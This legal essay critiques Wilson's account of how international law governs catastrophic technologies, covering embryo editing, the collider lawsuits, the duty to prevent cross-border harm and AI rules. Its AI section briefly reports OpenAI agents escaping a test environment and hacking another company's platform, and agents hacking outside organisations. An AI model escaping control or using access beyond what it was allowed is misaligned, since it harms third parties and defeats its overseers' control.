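Germany and the United Kingdom also never signed the treaty, yet both prohibit using edited embryos to start a pregnancy. The treaty's membership therefore understates how widely the practice is prohibited. By 2020, about 75 countries prohibited it, and none expressly permitted it.

Soft law applies worldwide but is less specific. UNESCO's Universal Declaration on the Human Genome and Human Rights (1997), which the UN General Assembly endorsed the next year, rejects the cloning of human beings. On heritable changes, it only asks an advisory committee to identify practices that "could be contrary to human dignity", and gives interventions in the germ line (eggs, sperm and embryos) as an example. Wilson also cites the World Health Assembly's non-binding condemnation of human cloning.

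### Crimes against humanity

Wilson disagrees with the political theorist Francis Fukuyama's argument that altering the essence of humanity could be a crime against humanity under the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court. Under the statute, such a crime must form part of a widespread or systematic attack "directed against any civilian population". Most states read "attack" as not requiring force, so Wilson accepts that a scientific programme might count as one. But he does not think it would be directed against people, because the scientists would be trying to improve them. If altered and unaltered humans later fought, the fighting might be criminal, but that would not make the earlier science a crime.

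Wilson's conclusion is sound, and he could have defended it more strongly. The accused must also have committed one of the acts listed in the statute, such as murder, enslavement or torture, and editing an embryo is not among them. The attack must further the policy of a state or organisation. Judges must interpret crimes strictly and may not extend them by analogy.

Wilson starts by asking whether heritable alteration violates human rights, but his answer is weak because he looks only at criminal law. Human rights treaties have separate rules, and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights prohibits medical experiments on people without their free consent. That would not ban gene editing as such, but it could matter a great deal if a scientist misled the parents.

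### The gene-edited babies of 2018

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. The girls' father had HIV, and He Jiankui had tried to make them resistant to infection by disabling CCR5, a gene for a protein that most strains of HIV use to enter cells. A third child from the project was born later. The medical case for the edits was weak, since clinics could already keep a father's HIV from reaching his children, and the edits did not reproduce the natural mutation known to give resistance.

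International law did very little. China was not a party to the Oviedo Convention and had signed but not ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The UNESCO declaration did not bind it, and no international body had the power to stop or punish the work. The WHO formed an expert committee, which in 2021 published a framework for governing gene editing that was also not binding.

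National law did more, but it acted late. Chinese ministry rules from 2003 prohibited genetically manipulating embryos for reproduction but carried no criminal penalty, so prosecutors charged He Jiankui with practising medicine illegally. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan. The court found that he and two colleagues had forged ethics documents. China then changed its criminal code, and since March 2021 implanting an edited embryo has carried up to seven years in prison in the most serious cases.

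The case supports Wilson's claim that the law was weak, because one determined scientist got past a ministry's rules and no treaty reinforced them. It offers much less support for calling the practice a global catastrophic risk. He Jiankui gravely wronged three children by exposing them to unknown medical dangers, but nothing spread to anyone else. The case is also a poor example of research moving to wherever the rules are loosest, since he broke the rules of the country where he already worked.

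No global treaty has followed. The organisers of an international summit on genome editing declared in 2023 that heritable editing remained "unacceptable at this time", but their statement had no legal force. Commercial interest has grown. In 2025 Preventive, a company in San Francisco, announced that it had raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be made safe. The United States has no permanent federal statute against heritable editing. Since 2015 Congress has used the annual budget to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, a restriction that lapses unless Congress renews it.

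## Where no specific treaty applied: court cases, customary law and AI

If no treaty covers a dangerous technology, people who fear it can still ask a court to stop it. Wilson examined one such campaign, against the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle collider near Geneva. A few critics feared that its collisions would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth, or a "strangelet", a speck of exotic matter that would convert the planet into the same matter. They went to court in several countries and failed each time. Wilson concluded that neither national nor international courts were equipped to handle technologies with a small chance of causing an enormous disaster.

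### The collider cases

In March 2008, Walter Wagner, a retired radiation safety officer, and Luis Sancho, a Spanish science writer, sued the US Department of Energy and others in the US District Court for the District of Hawaii. Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed the case, *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), that September. She held that American involvement in the collider was not a "major federal action", so the environmental law the two men relied on did not apply.

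Wagner's appeal failed in August 2010 for lack of standing, the right to bring a case. In American federal courts, a claimant must show an actual or threatened injury that the defendant caused and that a favourable ruling would probably put right. Symmetry's *LHC lawsuit dismissed by US court* (2010) quotes the judges, who found that Wagner needed to show a "credible threat of harm" but had alleged, at most, "potential adverse consequences".

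Wilson infers that catastrophic risks are nearly impossible to challenge in American courts unless judges weigh the size of the harm as well as its probability. One unpublished ruling is weak evidence for this, particularly because the case had other defects. The United States did not control the collider. It paid only 10 percent of the cost, according to the Atlantic Legal Foundation (2009), which filed a brief for a group of physicists, so withdrawing the money would not have stopped the project. A threat can also be "credible" without being probable. In 2006 the federal appeals court in Washington, DC let an environmental group challenge a rule on an ozone-destroying pesticide, even though each person's added lifetime risk of skin cancer was only about 1 in 200,000.

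That precedent would not have helped Wagner much, however. Suppose a group has 500,000 members, each with an independent 1 in 200,000 chance of cancer. The expected number of cases is 2.5, and the chance of at least one case is about 92 percent. If an experiment instead has a 1 in 200,000 chance of killing everybody, the expected number of deaths among the members is also 2.5, but the chance that any of them dies is 0.0005 percent. A court that asks whether somebody will probably suffer harm will therefore hear the cancer case but not the one about the experiment.

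Wilson's inference is therefore stronger than the evidence he gives for it. The Supreme Court had also made statistical arguments harder to make in 2009, when it ruled in *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* that an environmental group could not rely on the likelihood that some of its many members would suffer harm. Mank (2010) expected that decision to have its greatest effect in the Ninth Circuit, which heard Wagner's appeal.

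In the German case, a woman argued that Germany, as a member of CERN, had to make the laboratory limit the collider's energy to a "harmless amount". Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, in BVerfG (2010), found her complaint inadmissible because she had not substantiated it. She had to describe at least a conceivable way for the experiments to cause the supposed damage, however great it was. BreakingNews.ie's *Large Hadron Collider unlikely to cause apocalypse, court rules* reported that the judges also cited the "overwhelming scientific opinion" that there was no danger. Wilson describes the outcome fairly, although the source he cites dates from 2008, before the decision. The court's requirement seems reasonable, because without it anyone could stop any experiment by imagining a large enough disaster.

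At the European Court of Human Rights, opponents invoked the rights to life and to private and family life. The court took three days to refuse an emergency order, according to Science 2.0's *Stop CERN Euro Court Action Slips and Slides Forward*, and Wilson notes that it gave no reasons. The refusal was not a ruling on the merits, and Wilson could find no later decision. He might have made more of the obstacle posed by CERN's legal status. CERN is an intergovernmental organisation with immunity from national courts, and it is not a party to the European human rights convention, so the claimants had to pursue its member states.

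### Who assessed the danger

Wilson also complains that CERN's own scientists wrote almost all the safety reports on the collider. He suggests that rivalry might bias them, citing one scientist's worry that a shutdown would let a competing accelerator find the Higgs boson first. The reports found no danger, but Wilson objects that they never weighed the chance of catastrophe against the value of the experiment. He wants independent assessment to be compulsory for such technologies. In a footnote, he concedes that independent scientists later reviewed at least one report.

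He adds that nine days after the collider started, a faulty electrical connection melted, a tonne of helium escaped and the machine shut down for 14 months. Four engineering reviews had missed the fault. The missed fault is a good reason to distrust engineering reviews, but it has little to do with whether colliding protons can make a dangerous black hole.

The strongest evidence that the collider was safe came from astronomy and did not depend on trusting CERN. Cosmic rays have hit the Earth, the Sun and other stars for billions of years, many of them with more energy than the collider can produce. If such collisions destroyed planets or stars, astronomers would see the results. One gap in this argument was that black holes made by cosmic rays might fly straight through the Earth, while some made in the collider might be slow enough to stay. Physicists answered that white dwarfs and neutron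 stars are dense enough to trap the fast ones, and these stars have survived too.

To show that experts disagreed, Wilson sets two risk estimates against CERN's assurance. He attributes one, about 1 in 50 million, to the astronomer Martin Rees, but CERN has quoted Rees as saying that the collisions carried no risk and that its safety report was excellent. He attributes the other, between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000,000, to the philosopher Toby Ord, citing *Probing the Improbable* (2010) by Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg. This is misleading, because the paper is about how far to trust a safety argument and is not a forecast for the collider.

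Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg pointed out that a report which puts a risk at one in a billion may itself be wrong. The total probability of disaster is:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose that one careful safety report in a thousand has a serious flaw, and that the chance of disaster is 1 in 10,000 if this report is flawed. The second term is then 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the risk stated in the report. Both starting numbers are invented, and any estimate made this way depends on similar guesses. The formula still supports Wilson's proposal better than his own use of the paper does, because an independent team is more likely to find a flaw that the first team missed.

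The collider is still an awkward example for Wilson, because the courts reached the right result when they let a safe experiment go ahead. To show that the law fails, he needed a case in which judges turned away people with good evidence of a catastrophic risk.

### The 2026 suit against AI companies

A better test is the lawsuit that four non-profit groups, including Public Citizen, filed in San Francisco on 12 November 2026 against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), the groups want the court to bar each company from developing or deploying systems more capable than its best on the day of filing. They also want an order to stop AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research into more capable ones. They rely on California's law against unfair business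 practices and also allege a public nuisance.

Their evidence is very different from Wagner's. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with events that have already happened, such as an incident in which hundreds of OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped and hacked another company's platform in July. It then quotes the developers. Anthropic's chief executive has put the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25 percent, and the company told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident. Wilson worried about scientists who play down the dangers of their own work, but these companies have spoken openly about the dangers of theirs.

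The suit may also overcome the problem of standing. California requires a private claimant under this law to have lost money or property, and in 2023 the state's supreme court ruled that an organisation can meet this requirement by spending resources to counter a threat to its mission. One of the plaintiffs, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, says it shifted resources from other work to address AI risks. It can therefore base its right to sue on money it has already spent, without proving that a catastrophe is likely. A federal court would probably be less receptive, since the US Supreme Court held in 2024 that an organisation "cannot spend its way into standing".

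The plaintiffs would still have to persuade a judge that past hacking justifies a ban on future models. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) found no ruling or response from any defendant a day after the filing, and no outlet had reported a decision by early December.

Governments are also turning to the courts. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that in September Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. The motion was still pending in mid-November, though OpenAI said after the filing that it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. Eight other states want to stop the company from building self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values. According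 to Bot Mutiny, another lawsuit accuses several developers of illegally agreeing to slow down, so a company could be sued both for developing AI too quickly and for working with its rivals to avoid a race.

### The duty to prevent cross-border harm

A California court order would not restrain a developer in China, so Wilson's claim about international law depends on the legal duties governments owe one another. He wrote that countries were "more or less free" to develop these technologies, but he did not check whether customary law limited that freedom.

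Customary law has long limited what a state may allow on its territory, and three rulings on this were available to Wilson. In 1941 an arbitral tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes from a smelter in British Columbia that had damaged land in Washington State. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, confirmed in 1996 that states must ensure activities under their control respect the environment of other states. In 2010 it added that a state must assess the environmental impact of an industrial project that may do significant harm across a border.

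In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed a set of articles on preventing cross-border harm. Under Article 3 a state must take "all appropriate measures" to prevent significant harm to other states, or at least to minimise the risk. Other articles call for states to authorise hazardous activities in advance, assess the risk and notify the countries that may be harmed. Harm includes harm to people, so a virus that killed only humans would count.

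Article 2 addresses Wilson's problem almost exactly, because it defines the relevant risk to include "a low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm". A laboratory could not escape that definition by showing that an accident was unlikely, though it might escape the "sufficient likelihood" test in the biosafety agreement on liability that way.

The UN General Assembly commended the articles to governments, but they are not a binding treaty. Lawyers accept the basic duty of prevention as customary law more readily than they accept the detailed procedures. That duty requires due diligence, which means a state must take reasonable measures to prevent harm but does not have to guarantee success. According to the Commission's commentary, states are expected to take more care with more dangerous activities, but no rule translates this into a containment level for a virus or a test for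 an AI model. Even where states have a duty to assess environmental impact, national law determines what the assessment must contain.

The articles cover harm through an activity's "physical consequences", a phrase that fits an escaped virus well but AI less well. If an AI system helped to make a pathogen, the harm would clearly be physical. If it disabled hospital computers in another country, lawyers could argue about whether the resulting deaths were a physical consequence of the activity. They might also dispute which state was responsible if the developer, data centre and user were in three different countries.

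In July 2025 the ICJ strengthened the duty in a unanimous advisory opinion on climate change. It held that customary law requires states to use all the means at their disposal to prevent significant environmental harm, and that the standard of care is stringent because the threat is serious. A state may breach the duty by failing to regulate private companies. The court also treated precaution as part of due diligence, so a government cannot ignore a plausible risk just because the science is uncertain.

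The opinion is not binding, and it concerns a danger on which scientists overwhelmingly agree, so applying it to AI would need a further step. But it makes Wilson's phrase look too strong as a statement of law, because no state is free to ignore a serious danger to its neighbours. The phrase is more accurate as a description of practice, since a government can choose weak safeguards, call them appropriate and wait for another state to prove otherwise.

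### Precaution and the right to life

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that states already have a duty to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. Human rights law requires governments to protect life as well as to refrain from taking it. Experts disagree about the probability of extinction but generally accept that it is above zero. The precautionary principle, which Druzin and colleagues regard as a general principle of international law, prevents states from using that disagreement as an excuse to wait, so, they argue, governments must act now.

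Case law gives the first step some support. In 2004 the European Court of Human Rights found that Turkey had violated the right to life after a methane explosion at an Istanbul rubbish tip killed 39 people. Experts had warned the authorities about the gas two years earlier. The court held that states must regulate dangerous activities, including their licensing, operation and supervision. A government that ignored repeated expert warnings about an AI company would be in a similar position.

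States often deny that they owe human rights duties to people abroad, and the United States takes this view of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. This matters less for global catastrophic risks, because they also threaten a state's own population. The more serious gap is that China has never ratified the covenant.

The claim about precaution is less secure. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate the principle's exact contours. In 1998 the World Trade Organization's appeal judges declined to decide whether it was binding custom. The ICJ said in 2010 that a precautionary approach might help to interpret a treaty but did not reverse the burden of proof. A year later the international seabed tribunal saw only a "trend" towards making the approach custom. The 2025 climate opinion gives precaution a firmer place as part of the duty of due diligence, but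 that role is narrower than a separate rule that binds states on every subject.

Proof is a further difficulty. If any risk above zero were enough, governments would have had to regulate the collider because of strangelets, and almost every new technology after it. Precaution needs a threshold, and the German court's demand for a conceivable causal path is a sensible minimum. AI easily meets it. Developers have watched their systems escape from test environments, and Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war. This evidence is a good reason to act, but a court could not tell from it whether a state must license models, inspect laboratories or stop development altogether.

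Even a clear duty would be hard to enforce. The ICJ can decide a dispute only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, and neither the United States nor China accepts its jurisdiction over disputes in general. An emergency order also requires an imminent risk of irreparable harm. The court issued such an order in 1973, telling France to avoid nuclear tests that dropped fallout on Australia, but France continued testing in the atmosphere until 1974.

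### New rules for AI

International law has more rules on AI now than when Wilson called the technology "essentially unregulated". The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence opened for signature in September 2024, and Druzin and colleagues describe it as the first binding international treaty on AI risks. The convention requires parties to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and to consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban.

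Druzin and colleagues object that the convention does not specifically address existential risk. Its general wording could perhaps cover a threat to everyone's life, so the exemptions are a bigger problem. The convention excludes national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect national security. It also exempts research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company might therefore train a dangerous model and use it internally for months before most of the convention applied. The testing exception might bring the July 2026 escape under the convention, but only because the test had already gone wrong.

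For private companies, each party may either apply the treaty's obligations or take "other appropriate measures". Parties report to a conference that cannot impose penalties. The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, three of them from Council of Europe members. In its first year it received more than a dozen signatures, including from the United States and the European Union, but no ratifications. By Wilson's standard, the treaty is broad and aims to prevent harm, but it lacks specific safety measures, enforcement and universal membership.

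The EU's AI Act comes closer, as the EU's laboratory rules do for engineered microbes. It requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and the accompanying voluntary code names loss of control as one of them. Druzin and colleagues therefore slightly undersell the act when they say that it does not directly confront extinction. But it is regional law and has other limits. Bot Mutiny, citing Euronews, reports that EU officials have asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about agents that hacked outside organisations, and that legal experts dispute whether the act applies.

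The worldwide measures on AI are soft law. In 2025 the UN General Assembly created a panel of 40 scientific experts to report on AI each year, and an annual dialogue between governments. Both cover only non-military AI, and neither can make rules. The panel could still provide the shared account of the evidence that customary law needs for judging whether a government has been careful enough.

Governments have recognised the danger more openly in summit declarations. At Bletchley Park, England, in 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, accepted that the most capable models might cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The next year in Seoul, 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy models if they could not keep the risks below thresholds that the companies would set themselves. These promises are the kind of voluntary guideline that Lerner favoured, and no court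 can enforce them as international law. The same is true of the White House accord that OpenAI and Anthropic signed in September 2026. According to EconoTimes, it calls for outside safety checks but sets no compulsory timetable or sanction.

### Nanotechnology and the charge of fragmentation

Nanotechnology has attracted much less new law, and no treaty deals specifically with it. In 2013 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, recommended that its members adapt their existing chemical rules to manufactured nanomaterials, and since 2020 the EU has required companies to supply specific safety data on them. These measures address toxicity, but no comparable measures cover the self-replicating machines that worried Wilson more. Nobody has built such a machine, and Wilson reports that some experts thought runaway replication extremely unlikely. A nanotechnology weapon might fall under the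 bans on chemical or biological weapons, depending on how it worked.

*The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (2020), Luke Kemp and Catherine Rhodes's survey of international arrangements for eight kinds of hazard, offers a check on Wilson's wider complaint. They called the system as a whole fragmented and insufficient, and found clusters of dedicated law on nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and chemical and biological weapons, but little or nothing on catastrophic uses of AI. Their survey was much broader than Wilson's work and still found the gap he had asserted for AI, although they worked at a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk and so shared many of his concerns.

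They also doubted how well the rules worked in the areas with the most law, which complicates Wilson's case for another treaty. Suppose a company uses AI to design a virus for vaccine research. The Cartagena Protocol applies to the modified organism, the Biological Weapons Convention to its purpose, the International Health Regulations to an outbreak, and customary law to harm abroad. The AI convention, once in force, may exempt the research that produced the design. Each covers part of the danger, but none requires anyone to assess all of it before the work begins.
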